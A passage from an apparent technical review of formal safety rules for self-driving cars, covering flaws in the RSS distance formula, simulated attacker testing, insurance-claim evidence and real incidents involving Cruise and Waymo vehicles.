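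The car must also respond to commands as the proof assumes. In the default version of the simulator that Prebet and colleagues used, the "brake" command only lowers a target speed. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would lower the target to 15 and speed up. The proof did not apply to this version, so they had to change the settings and train a new network.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) examines how closely the steering and speed controller in Autoware, an open-source driving system, follows a planned path. Ishii proved that a simplified model of the controller stays close to the path and can reach the next target point at about the right speed. He then ran 163 driving tasks on each of two simulators to check whether the real software met the conditions of the proof, allowing errors of 0.2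 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed.

| Result for each recorded stretch of driving | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Met the conditions and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met the conditions but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a condition but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not meet the starting condition | 9.4% | 11.2% |

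The zeros mean that the software never missed a target while meeting its conditions, which supports the proof. However, Ishii analysed the recordings afterwards and left enforcement during driving for future work, so the results do not show whether a warning would come early enough for the car to brake. The percentages also leave out the tasks that produced no logs because planning or control failed, 7 on the simple simulator and 19 on the detailed one.

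Handing over control takes time, and the delay matters more if the planner is not in the car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) studies a car whose planner can run on a remote server over a mobile network. The simulation used response times of 0.319 seconds for the car's own planner and 0.450 seconds for the remote one. Switching back to the car's planner took 0.054 seconds with preparation and 0.096 seconds without.

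They added a "guarded" state between safe and dangerous, in which the gap is too short for the remote planner but still long enough for the car to switch back to its own planner and respond. In the motorway example, this state covers gaps between about 53 and 56 metres. The car runs its own planner at a low update rate in this state so that the planner can take over quickly. If the gap falls below the guarded range, the car switches to its own planner and begins the proper response.

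On seven occasions in eight test drives on real roads, the car entered the guarded state and returned to safety without switching. It came dangerously close to another vehicle ten times, and in four of these cases it had skipped the guarded state, so it had no time to prepare. These counts do not show how often such moments occur in normal traffic, because the researchers used a second car to provoke some of them and had lengthened the response times.

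The response times from the simulation are 99th percentiles, so about one response in a hundred takes longer. At ten responses a second, that happens about once every ten seconds. Dehler and colleagues consider this acceptable because the next response is due a tenth of a second later and will probably be on time. But a strict proof needs a maximum response time that the car never exceeds. Heavy traffic can also slow the computer down, as they note, so late responses may come in clusters when there are more vehicles to avoid.

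### Whether the checker blocks useful driving

One objection is that no checker can be both safe and useful. A checker that accounts for everything other drivers might do will keep making the car brake, while one that considers only what they will probably do cannot prove that the manoeuvres it approves are safe. Althoff said that the group's safety module did not reduce driving performance in simulations (TUM, 2020). Later experiments by Lin and colleagues provide figures for testing the objection.

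They compared four versions of their checker with DiLu, an earlier system in which a language model drives without a formal safety check. "Single" means the checker predicts one likely path for each vehicle, and "all" means it covers every possible path within its assumptions. The ranges cover three levels of traffic, with 30 runs at each.

| System | Runs without a collision | Time steps using the fallback | Distance travelled |
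|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | None | 95–117 m |
| Single, no traffic rules | 73–83% | 6.5–7.3% | 94–114 m |
| Single, with traffic rules | 97–100% | 25.0–26.1% | 68–84 m |
| All, no traffic rules | 100% | 3.8–7.9% | 86–114 m |
| All, with traffic rules | 100% | 25.8–26.9% | 70–86 m |

Without traffic rules, the checker that covered all paths intervened about as often as the one that used single predictions, but it prevented every collision. The car covered 1 to 12 per cent less distance, with almost no loss in the lightest traffic. This loss is modest, so the objection is too strong as a general claim about checkers.

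When the checker also enforced traffic rules, the car used the fallback in about a quarter of time steps and travelled 16 to 25 per cent less far than with the same checker without the rules. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the car already too close to the vehicle ahead, so it had to brake first. Each run lasted only six seconds, so a quarter of the time steps is about a second and a half of braking. The proportion might be much lower on a longer drive, but in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to restore it each time.

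The intervention rate also depends on how well the planner drives. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller model on recordings of human motorway driving and tested them on 800 recorded city scenes. The checker accepted each model's first choice in more than 99 per cent of the scenes, although the test left out the traffic rules and used the recorded movements of other vehicles. A planner trained on good driving may therefore seldom need the fallback, while the checker still covers the planner's mistakes.

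## Finding the cases where the rules fail

A checker can make a learned planner follow the rules, but a car that obeys them may still crash. A formula may be wrong, the road or the brakes may not perform as assumed, or another road user may do something the rules treat as unreasonable. Engineers find such cases by analysing the formulas and using software to simulate hostile traffic.

### Touching before either car has stopped

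The RSS formula for following distance can fail if the rear car brakes harder than the front one. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study funded by Intel, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) worked out how much room the cars need in that case. They had first rederived the formula from stopping distances and got the same result. They found the fault only when they modelled the cars' positions throughout the braking.

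Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second comes up behind one travelling at 20. The front car brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car holds its speed for a response time of half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of

$$30 \times 0.5 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 8} - \frac{20^2}{2 \times 4} = 15 + 56.25 - 50 = 21.25 \text{ metres}.$$

The table follows both cars from the moment the front one starts to brake:

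| Time | Rear car's speed | Front car's speed | Gap lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 0 m |
| 0.5 s | 30 m/s | 18 m/s | 5.5 m |
| 3.5 s | 6 m/s | 6 m/s | 23.5 m |
| 5 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 21.25 m |

The rear car gains on the front one until their speeds match at 3.5 seconds. The rear car then stops first, so the gap widens again by 2.25 metres. The cars therefore need to start 23.5 metres apart to avoid a collision. If they start 21.25 metres apart, they collide after about 2.4 seconds, while the rear car is still 4.2 metres per second faster.

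Koopman and colleagues repair the formula by adding a second distance, the gap lost by the time the speeds match:

$$(v_r - v_f)\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{\text{max,accel}} + a_{\text{max,brake}})\rho^2 + \frac{\bigl[v_r - v_f + (a_{\text{max,accel}} + a_{\text{max,brake}})\rho\bigr]^2}{2(a_{\text{min,brake}} - a_{\text{max,brake}})}.$$

In the example, this is 5.5 + 18 metres. If the rear car is faster at the end of the response time and can brake harder, the safe gap is the larger of this distance and the original one. The repair as printed is too strict when the front car is very slow, because that car may stop before the speeds match, and the formula then gives it a negative speed, as if it were rolling backwards. With the front car at 5 metres per second instead of 20, the repaired formula gives 104 metres, though 68 would be enough. The error is on the safe side, and checking when the front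 car stops would remove it.

The original proof excludes such cases, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state the condition on braking only in the middle of the proof, so an engineer who copies the formula could easily miss it. The usual values of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one satisfy the condition. It is more likely to fail if designers fit the values to individual vehicles, as *SafeCast* does. The proof might then not cover a car with excellent brakes behind a heavily loaded lorry.

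### Ice, hills and worn brakes

Even the repaired formula needs to know how hard each vehicle can brake, which depends partly on the road. The tyres can exert a braking force no greater than the coefficient of friction, written here as $f$, times the force pressing the car onto the road. A slope reduces that force slightly, and gravity also pulls the car downhill. On a descent at angle $\theta$, the hardest possible braking is

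$$a = g\,(f\cos\theta - \sin\theta),$$

where $g$ is 9.8 m/s². With a coefficient of 0.8, typical of dry tarmac, a car can brake at 7.8 m/s² on the flat and 6.8 m/s² on a descent of one in ten. With a coefficient of 0.1, as on ice, it can manage 1 m/s² on the flat. On the same hill it cannot slow down at all.

Tyres also have less grip left for braking in a bend, because they have to turn the car as well as slow it. A car travelling at 25 metres per second round a bend with a radius of 125 metres needs a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². If the tyres can supply 8 m/s² in total, about 6.2 m/s² is left for braking.

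The car's own condition can also affect its braking. Koopman and colleagues list overheated or wet brakes, cold tyres, worn tread and unexpected effects of stability control. A modest loss of braking can cause a serious crash. In the earlier motorway example, the ego vehicle follows the lorry at 78 metres and must be able to brake at 4 m/s². If it speeds up during its response time as the formula allows, but can then brake at only 3 m/s², it hits the stationary lorry at 13.5 m/s, or almost 50 km/h.

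The vehicle in front may brake harder than expected, for instance because its owner has fitted better brakes or tyres. Few vehicles can brake at more than 1 g, but it is physically possible, since some materials have a coefficient of friction above 1. Manufacturers could limit braking electronically, but cars would then take longer to stop in other emergencies.

Measuring a road's average grip does not guarantee a safe following distance either. In snow, the lorry may brake on a cleared wheel track while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, is on ice. Grip can also change during braking, for example if a car runs from dry tarmac onto ice halfway down a hill. The car may have kept the correct distance by every measurement available when it started to brake.

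### Proving safety one small domain at a time

A manufacturer could protect the car by assuming the worst slope, grip and brakes everywhere. Koopman and colleagues point out that this might mean leaving a kilometre between cars on a warm summer day. They also reject putting probability distributions into the formula, because the result would no longer be a proof.

Their alternative is to divide the car's operational design domain into many micro operational design domains, each with strict limits on conditions such as slope, grip and braking. Engineers prove a safe distance for the worst case within those limits, and the car switches between domains as conditions change. Some of their example distances are below, in metres. Both vehicles are travelling at 25 metres per second, and the ego vehicle takes half a second to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 0.3 g.

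| Hardest braking by the vehicle in front | Ego vehicle can brake at 0.05–0.1 g | Ego vehicle can brake at 0.3–0.4 g | Ego vehicle can brake at 0.6–1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621.0 | 25.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.7–1 g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 |
| Above 1 g | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 |

The bottom row sets no upper limit on braking, so its distances assume the vehicle in front stops instantly. If every car kept 727 metres from the one ahead, a lane could carry about 120 cars an hour. At 40.5 metres, which suits good brakes on a dry road, it could carry nearly 2,000. Most of the benefit therefore comes from recognising ordinary conditions instead of treating them as icy.

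Every new domain needs its own analysis and tests, so Koopman and colleagues would define narrow domains only for common conditions, such as driving at 54 to 56 miles an hour on a fairly flat, dry, divided highway. They would group rare conditions into broad domains with long gaps between vehicles. A manufacturer could start by limiting the car to 20 kilometres an hour in many situations and raise the limit as engineers analyse more domains.

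The proofs also depend on the car choosing the right domain. A car that wrongly believes the vehicle in front can brake at no more than 0.3 g might follow it at 2.2 metres at motorway speed, relying on a valid proof for the wrong conditions. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that their method may look as if it only moves uncertainty from one place to another. They answer that it lets engineers use different methods to assess whether the car is safe in given conditions and how likely it is to have misjudged them. They suggest that the car could test its brakes occasionally and use weather reports or messages from other vehicles as evidence.

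A harder problem arises at the moment of switching. A car that can brake at 0.6 g or more needs 40.5 metres behind a vehicle that can brake at 1 g. If the road turns icy and the car can count on only 0.1 g, the safe distance in the table rises to 338 metres, and the car is suddenly almost 300 metres too close. Because the RSS proof assumes a safe starting gap, the car must switch before it reaches the ice, for example by slowing down ahead of a bridge in near-freezing weather. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching for future work. Without it, separate proofs for each domain do not prove that the whole journey is safe.

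### Road users who break the assumptions

A sudden cut-in also removes the safe gap that the proof assumes at the start. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves in 15 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, which is travelling at 25. The safe distance is 92 metres. If the other driver holds a steady speed, moderate braking is enough to avoid a collision: the gap shrinks by 5 metres during a one-second response and by about 3 more while the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s². But if the other driver brakes at 8 m/s² straight after cutting in, the ego vehicle cannot avoid a collision by braking, even at 8 m/s².

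Under RSS, the other driver is at fault and the ego vehicle must take evasive action if it can, but no rule can give it back the room it has lost. Braking hard at the last moment may endanger the vehicle behind. *Vision Zero* warns that when RSS intervenes in a car with a human driver, sudden strong braking might itself be dangerous. It proposes intervening earlier and more smoothly, which works only if there are early signs of danger.

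Another driver can also reveal a danger too late, as in the earlier case of the hidden stationary car. Whether the ego vehicle can still stop in time depends on its following distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second and the front car, which is 5 metres long, swerves 10 metres before the obstacle. An ego vehicle following at 78 metres is then 93 metres from the obstacle. If it holds its speed for a one-second response, it can stop by braking at 4.6 m/s². The quicker car described earlier responds in half a second and always brakes at 6 m/s² or more, so it may follow at 30 metres. It would then be only 45 metres from the obstacle and would need to brake at 9.6 m/s², above the 8 m/s² limit used for evasive braking.

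Better brakes and reactions justify a shorter gap only while the car in front stays within the rules' assumptions. Part of the distance saved was margin for surprises like this one. A message from another vehicle about the obstacle would help, but Koopman and colleagues would use such messages only as evidence when choosing a domain, since they may be wrong or missing.

RSS also makes strong assumptions about pedestrians. Where there is no marked route, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a person can change direction only so quickly and, in an emergency, will continue in a straight line after the response time. Someone who steps out, sees the car and turns back may break the straight-line assumption.

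Koopman and colleagues propose changing the car's operating domain according to how likely a child is to run into the road. The car could assume a low risk in the middle of the night and a higher one when children are nearby. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should slow right down and expect a child to follow. With a one-second response and braking of 4 m/s², a car needs 38 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour but only about 9 from 20. Adjusting the assumed risk in this way is closer to how a careful driver behaves than keeping it fixed.

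People might also take advantage of a car that they know will yield. Under RSS, a car with a green light must still brake for a pedestrian who enters the road at a safe distance. At 50 kilometres an hour, with the usual values, that distance is about 46 metres. A pedestrian who knows this can step out 50 metres ahead whenever they like, and another driver can keep pulling in front of the car at just over the safe distance. RSS assigns responsibility only for accidents, so it holds nobody responsible for the delay. This is a deduction from the rules, not an observed pattern. If it became common, the police could fine people who cross on red, but the car could discourage them only by sometimes refusing to stop.

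The verdict can also be wrong when a driver breaks a rule to help someone. Suppose that, to shield a fallen cyclist, a car steers sideways faster than RSS allows, and another car hits it. RSS would hold the first car responsible. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises this kind of objection and proposes a measure based on restricted movement, like the one George and colleagues use. Such a measure could also help train cars to navigate responsibly, but a car cannot work out its legal duty from the measure as easily as it can check a distance.

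### Searching for crashes the car should have avoided

Engineers cannot list every traffic situation by hand, so they also train software to look for failures. A simulated attacker can easily cause a crash by ramming the tested car, but engineers learn little from such a crash about how well the car drives. Researchers therefore began using RSS as a filter. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) uses the RSS rules on following and sideways distance to assign responsibility for the crashes it finds. In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the attacker earns its reward only if the tested car is responsible.

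RSS can also pick out failures that people would miss. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) describes a simulated test, one of 1,000, in which the ego vehicle drove between two other cars. It violated RSS with respect to the car on its left, but an observer might have looked for the fault on its right, where it came close to the other car.

The method that Xiao and colleagues published in May 2026, called CARS, is more elaborate. It has four steps:

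1. Ten times a second, a classifier scores the surrounding vehicles on 13 measurements, such as distance and closing speed, and picks the one best placed to threaten the tested car. A different vehicle takes over as attacker only after it has ranked first five times in a row. This happened in 12 to 16 per cent of runs.
2. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic driving step by step, generates the attacker's next two seconds of movement. It learned from recorded traffic and can represent eight alternative patterns of movement at once.
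3. Further training rewards the attacker for approaching the tested car and colliding with it.
4. After a collision, the program replays the scene with the attacker's path unchanged and a reference driver in control of the tested car's speed. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the tested car is responsible.

Although the method is described as "attribution-aware", the reward in step 3 does not depend on responsibility. The attacker learns to cause collisions, and the program assigns responsibility afterwards. This makes the method less direct than the 2020 one, but its attackers drove plausibly and left the tested car a chance to avoid the collision. Xiao and colleagues compared it with two earlier learned methods, STRIVE and SafeSim, and with a rule-based attacker that steers to intercept the car. Their main reference driver was the Fuzzy Safety Model from the UN regulation.

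| Method | Collisions the reference driver would have avoided | Time steps with implausible movement by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.39% |
| Rule-based interception | 21.1% | 73.08% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

SafeSim's figure comes from about 29 collisions, so it is much less certain than CARS's, which comes from 408. When the researchers reduced the attacker's eight patterns to one, the share of avoidable collisions fell to 45.2 per cent, so much of the improvement depends on using eight patterns. The attacker also worked against two other planners without retraining, and 87.8 and 86.0 per cent of those collisions were avoidable.

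The reference driver could have prevented 129 of the 362 avoidable collisions with no more than comfortable braking. These cases are the most useful to an engineer because they reveal mistakes in fairly easy situations. The total is harder to interpret. The reference driver can only brake, so other manoeuvres might have prevented more collisions. But if the Fuzzy Safety Model is overly careful, as Olleja and colleagues suggest, a careful human might have avoided fewer.

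CARS tests learned planners that RSS does not constrain, so most of its crashes are failures of those planners rather than of RSS. The replays give some indication of how RSS itself would perform, and in them a driver following RSS would have failed to avoid only 12 of the 408 collisions. Every reference driver would have failed to avoid nine of these, but at least one would have avoided each of the other three. At German roundabouts, the RSS driver would have failed to avoid 29.3 per cent of the collisions. These crashes do not contradict the RSS proof, because the attackers need not obey the rules, but they show that the proof's assumptions matter more on some roads than on others.

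CARS uses one attacker at a time, and every road user in its tests is a vehicle. It therefore cannot find crashes that several drivers cause together, or crashes involving pedestrians, for whom the RSS assumptions seem weakest.

*ScenePilot* looks for similar failures by training an attacker to produce situations that are possible to survive but that the tested planner cannot handle. It uses its physical-limit version of the RSS distances to train the attacker.

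### Searches based on temporal logic

Engineers can also write the attack in temporal logic. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each vehicle a role and states which vehicle each part of the formula may move. A language model drafts the formula from a description such as "a car cuts in at a short gap", and a program checks the draft for errors.

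The roles solve a problem that arises when a program plans the attack and the response together. The formula requires the ego vehicle to stay safe, and the program can satisfy this by moving the attacker out of the way, which removes the attack. Alternatively, the attacker may follow the ego vehicle as it tries to escape. Zeng and colleagues plan the attack first, against an ego vehicle that does not react, and then hold the attacker's path fixed while they plan the response. The ego vehicle may react only once the attack is visible. In one cut-in, it then brakes at 2.8 m/s² and avoids the collision, so a planner that crashes in the same scene has missed an available escape.

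The share of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher than with a conventional method tuned separately for each type of attack. Starting from written descriptions, the system produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation. Learned planners failed more often in these scenarios than in the traffic the researchers had used to build the scenarios, and further training on the scenarios reduced the failures. The size of the improvement depended on the time gap that the formula required the ego vehicle to keep in its response, so someone still has to choose a good value for that gap.

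Other searches look for violations of a whole set of rules. *ScenicRules* (2026) tests driving systems in 200 common scenarios and 27 based on collision reports, with rules ranked by priority. It counts a run as a failure if the car breaks at least one rule. It also records which rules the car breaks together, since a single traffic scene can produce several kinds of failure. A count of failures alone would not distinguish a minor breach from a collision.

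Some reported violations may be faults in the formula. *ROMAN* (2026) tests driving systems against Chinese traffic law in signal temporal logic. One provision permits drivers to turn right on a red light if they do not impede other vehicles or pedestrians. In simplified form, the formula is

$$(\text{red light} \wedge \text{turning right} \wedge \text{junction near} \wedge \text{nobody with priority ahead}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,n]}(\text{speed} > \text{threshold}).$$

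The formula requires the car to exceed a certain speed within a time limit, but the law only permits it to go, so a car that waits for green violates the formula without breaking the law. A tester may still want to know about a car that waits needlessly and holds up traffic, but it would be wrong to report this as a breach of the law. Engineers need to compare the formula with the statute before they change the planner to remove such a violation.

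## Judging the rules by crashes on public roads

Simulated attackers can show how a planner fails, but not how often it would fail among real drivers. Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles to provide some evidence about that. The evidence about RSS is indirect, because there is no public sign that Waymo or Cruise, which has since closed its taxi service, built its planner on RSS. Even so, insurance claims indicate how rarely a driverless car can be at fault, and official reports on individual incidents contain enough detail to work out what a formal rule would have required.

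### RSS in Mobileye's vehicles

Shashua's claim that RSS agrees with common sense across 37 types of crash is based on Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, had compiled the list of crash types from crash records. For each type the paper covers, Mobileye works out which road user failed to make the proper response. Most verdicts are unsurprising. For example, drivers are to blame if they run into a slowing car or drift into an occupied lane.

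RSS's verdict is less intuitive when a car without priority pulls out while a car on the main road still has room to stop, and the main-road driver fails to brake. RSS may blame only the main-road driver. Mobileye concedes that people would often blame the other driver too, but replies that RSS only has to rule out one error, which is clearing the automated car when people would blame it. That bias is sensible for a planner because it makes the car more careful, but it would be a poor way to settle a claim if the main-road driver were human.

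Mobileye, which developed RSS, did the analysis itself and supplied both the common-sense verdicts and the RSS ones. The analysis also leaves out crashes involving only one road user, such as those caused by loss of control or vehicle failure. Two of Waymo's recalls in 2026 concern similar dangers. According to NHTSA, the cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, or enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. A rule about distances to other vehicles does not forbid either of these actions.

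As of December 2026, there seems to be no large public record of crashes or claims for a driverless fleet known to use RSS. Mobileye's filings to investors describe RSS as part of the driving policy in its more automated systems, and the company lists a 2019 Chinese industry standard based on RSS, but neither shows how well RSS performs on the road. *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (Popa, 2026) reports that more than 230 million cars contain the company's technology, but most of these have a human driver and only basic driver assistance. The planned robotaxi service has not started.

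### Counting crashes and counting fault

Waymo's record is much larger, covering more than 270 million miles to the end of June 2026. Over that distance, it reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These figures count every crash, including those in which another driver ran into a stationary Waymo car.

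Liability claims come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do, because an insurer normally pays one only if its customer was legally responsible. In 2024, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re published a comparison of claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Their human baseline came from about 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. The table shows their results beside Waymo's crash counts. The crash counts are estimates calculated from the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and those for serious crashes cover only the period to March 2026.

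| Measure | Miles | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims | 25.3 million | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury claims | 25.3 million | 2 | 26 | 92% |
| Injury crashes, whoever was at fault | 270 million | about 185 | about 1,030 | 82% |
| Serious injury or fatal crashes, whoever was at fault | 220 million | about 3 | about 50 | 94% |

The human baseline is therefore about one bodily injury claim per million miles, and Waymo's rate is about one per 13 million. Waymo's rate is based on only two claims, so chance could have affected it a lot. Even if the human baseline is exact, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 72 to 99 per cent. The study also covers less than a tenth of the distance Waymo has now driven.

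Claims are an imperfect measure of fault. Waymo's cameras record every collision, so the company may defeat doubtful claims that a human driver would lose, but a rich company may also attract more doubtful claims. The law also affects the count. Koopman (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, argues that manufacturers should owe a duty of care for their computer drivers, which would let an injured person sue for ordinary negligence instead of having to prove that the product was defective.

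The crash counts address one worry about blame-based driving, that a car might avoid fault while doing nothing about other people's mistakes. If every crash were a two-car collision caused by one driver, a car that never caused a crash but did nothing to avoid those caused by others would have about half as many crashes as a human driver. Single-vehicle crashes make a larger reduction possible, but 82 per cent would be hard to reach this way, so Waymo's cars probably also avoid many crashes that other drivers would have caused.

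None of this is evidence for RSS in particular. If anything, Waymo's record suggests that a company can keep its rate of at-fault crashes low without it. The record also reflects the whole service, including sensors, maps, remote staff and the choice of roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped.

Mobileye aims to reduce at-fault accidents a thousandfold, which is far more than these figures could confirm. Measured by injury claims, that would mean about one claim per billion miles. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 billion miles without a claim, by the same reasoning that shows test mileage is impractical for verifying death rates.

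### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a street in San Francisco against a red signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

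| Time from the taxi's impact | Event | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She steps onto the crossing, and soon enters the taxi's lane | 2.5 m/s |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the taxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 6.0 m/s |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her | 7.9 m/s |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane again, 6.6 m ahead | 8.2 m/s |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's software commands braking and steering | 8.5 m/s |
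| 0 s | The taxi hits her | 8.3 m/s |
| +1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop | 0 m/s |
| +1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over | up to 3.4 m/s |

The RSS distance rule would probably have allowed the taxi to accelerate towards the crossing. With the rule's usual values, a car at 6 metres per second needs about 15 metres to stop. The taxi covered about 17 metres between the moment the pedestrian left its lane and the moment the Nissan hit her, and it was still behind the Nissan then, so it had just enough room throughout.

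When she reappeared 6.6 metres ahead, the same rule required a gap of 22 metres. Under RSS, the taxi would therefore not be responsible, provided it responded properly. It began to respond after about half a second, well within the one second allowed. But the investigators found that it would have missed her completely if it had started braking at once, so a response time of one second would have excused a computer that could have done better.

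RSS also could not have detected the danger earlier, because it compares the ego vehicle with one road user at a time and this danger arose between two others. The taxi's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that could meet, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. Cruise staff called the idea of anticipating such an event an "insane hypothetical", although the investigators thought that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

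A rule taken from traffic law would have been more useful. California requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crossing to take due care, and to slow down or do whatever else the pedestrian's safety requires. The taxi more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would leave the lane in time. Suppose a checker had enforced the formula "always, if a pedestrian is on the crossing ahead, do not accelerate". At a steady 2.5 metres per second, the taxi would have been some 15 metres further back when the Nissan hit her, and it could have stopped easily.

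That formula is stricter than the statute, which lets drivers protect pedestrians in other ways. It would hold up traffic whenever someone was still on the far side of a wide road. But the behaviour may have happened more than once. When NHTSA investigated Cruise, it also found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crossings.

The dragging is a separate failure. The taxi's software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull out of traffic. The taxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote operator could assess the scene. It might have continued for 30 metres if its wheels had not begun to slip against her body.

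The RSS rule against setting off when too close to someone applied, but it would not have helped, because the software had lost track of the pedestrian and had no distance to check. The car had detected the collision, so a rule requiring it to stay still after a collision until a person confirmed that it was safe to move would have worked better. Koopman argues that this situation should at least have required approval from the remote staff. Such a rule would cause more cars to block the road after minor bumps, and blocked roads were already a source of tension between Cruise and the city.

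Pulling over was the dangerous choice here, although it was also meant to be the safe fallback. The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so the taxi behaved as designed. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, it would happen 3 to 27 times over the distance Waymo has now driven. Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was.

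The police judged the Nissan's driver "most at fault". Cruise (2024) gave the California regulator a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which observes that the accident would not have happened but for that driver. This is true of the first injury and everything after it, but the pedestrian also would not have been dragged if the taxi had not pulled over.

Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's executives were "fixated" on correcting news reports that their car had caused the accident. When they met regulators the next day, they played or tried to play a video that included the dragging, but did not mention the dragging themselves. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. This was a failure of management rather than of any formal rule, but it shows how a company that judges its car by who caused a collision can be right about the cause and still overlook the harm the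 car did next.

### Waymo and the school buses

The law that Waymo's cars broke around school buses is unusually clear. In Texas, a driver who meets a stopped school bus with its signals on must stop, and must stay stopped until the signals go off, the bus moves or its driver waves the car on. In temporal logic, the second part is

$$G\bigl(\text{stopped for bus} \Rightarrow (\text{standing still}\; U\; (\text{signals off} \vee \text{bus moving} \vee \text{waved on}))\bigr).$$

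In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a student was crossing the street.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars also had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what others intended to do. A car stopped for a school bus could now determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated every affected car so that staying stopped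 for a school bus took precedence.

The planner resolved a conflict between two reasonable aims the wrong way. The formula would have helped if a checker had enforced it, even when this meant overriding the planner. The cars had recognised the buses and were already yielding to them, so the checker would have had the information it needed. RSS would not have helped much, because a car driving past a stationary bus keeps a safe distance from everyone in view. The limited-visibility rule might slow the car down in case a child emerged, but it would not make the car wait.

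An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

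The formula alone could not have prevented this, because if the checker had accepted the assistant's answer, it would have recorded the signals as off and let the car go. The checker would also have needed a rule about evidence, for example that the car stays stopped unless its own cameras also show the signals off. The car would sometimes wait longer than necessary, but school buses seldom stop for long.

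The update did not end the violations. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. On 6 November 2026, the agency opened a review covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate. A review is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

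Liability claims and crash rates would show almost none of this, because the violations in the recall report injured nobody and added to neither count. A company that judged its cars only by at-fault crashes would have had no reason to correct the violations until a car hit a child.

### A child hidden by a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle, and its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before the impact. It also said an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. NHTSA recorded one injury and opened an investigation.

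RSS has a specific test for collisions with pedestrians who emerge from a hidden place. The car must keep to a reasonable speed, must not accelerate during its response time, and must then brake until it stops or the collision happens. Its average speed from the moment the pedestrian became visible until the collision must also be lower than the pedestrian's. If the car fails any part of the test, it is responsible for the collision.

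By Waymo's figures, its car slowed from 7.6 to about 2.7 metres per second. Even if it braked steadily from the first instant, it would have averaged about 5 metres per second, or 18 kilometres an hour. In Mobileye's example, a child chasing a ball runs at 10 kilometres an hour. Under RSS, the car would be responsible however quickly it reacted, unless this child was running much faster than that.

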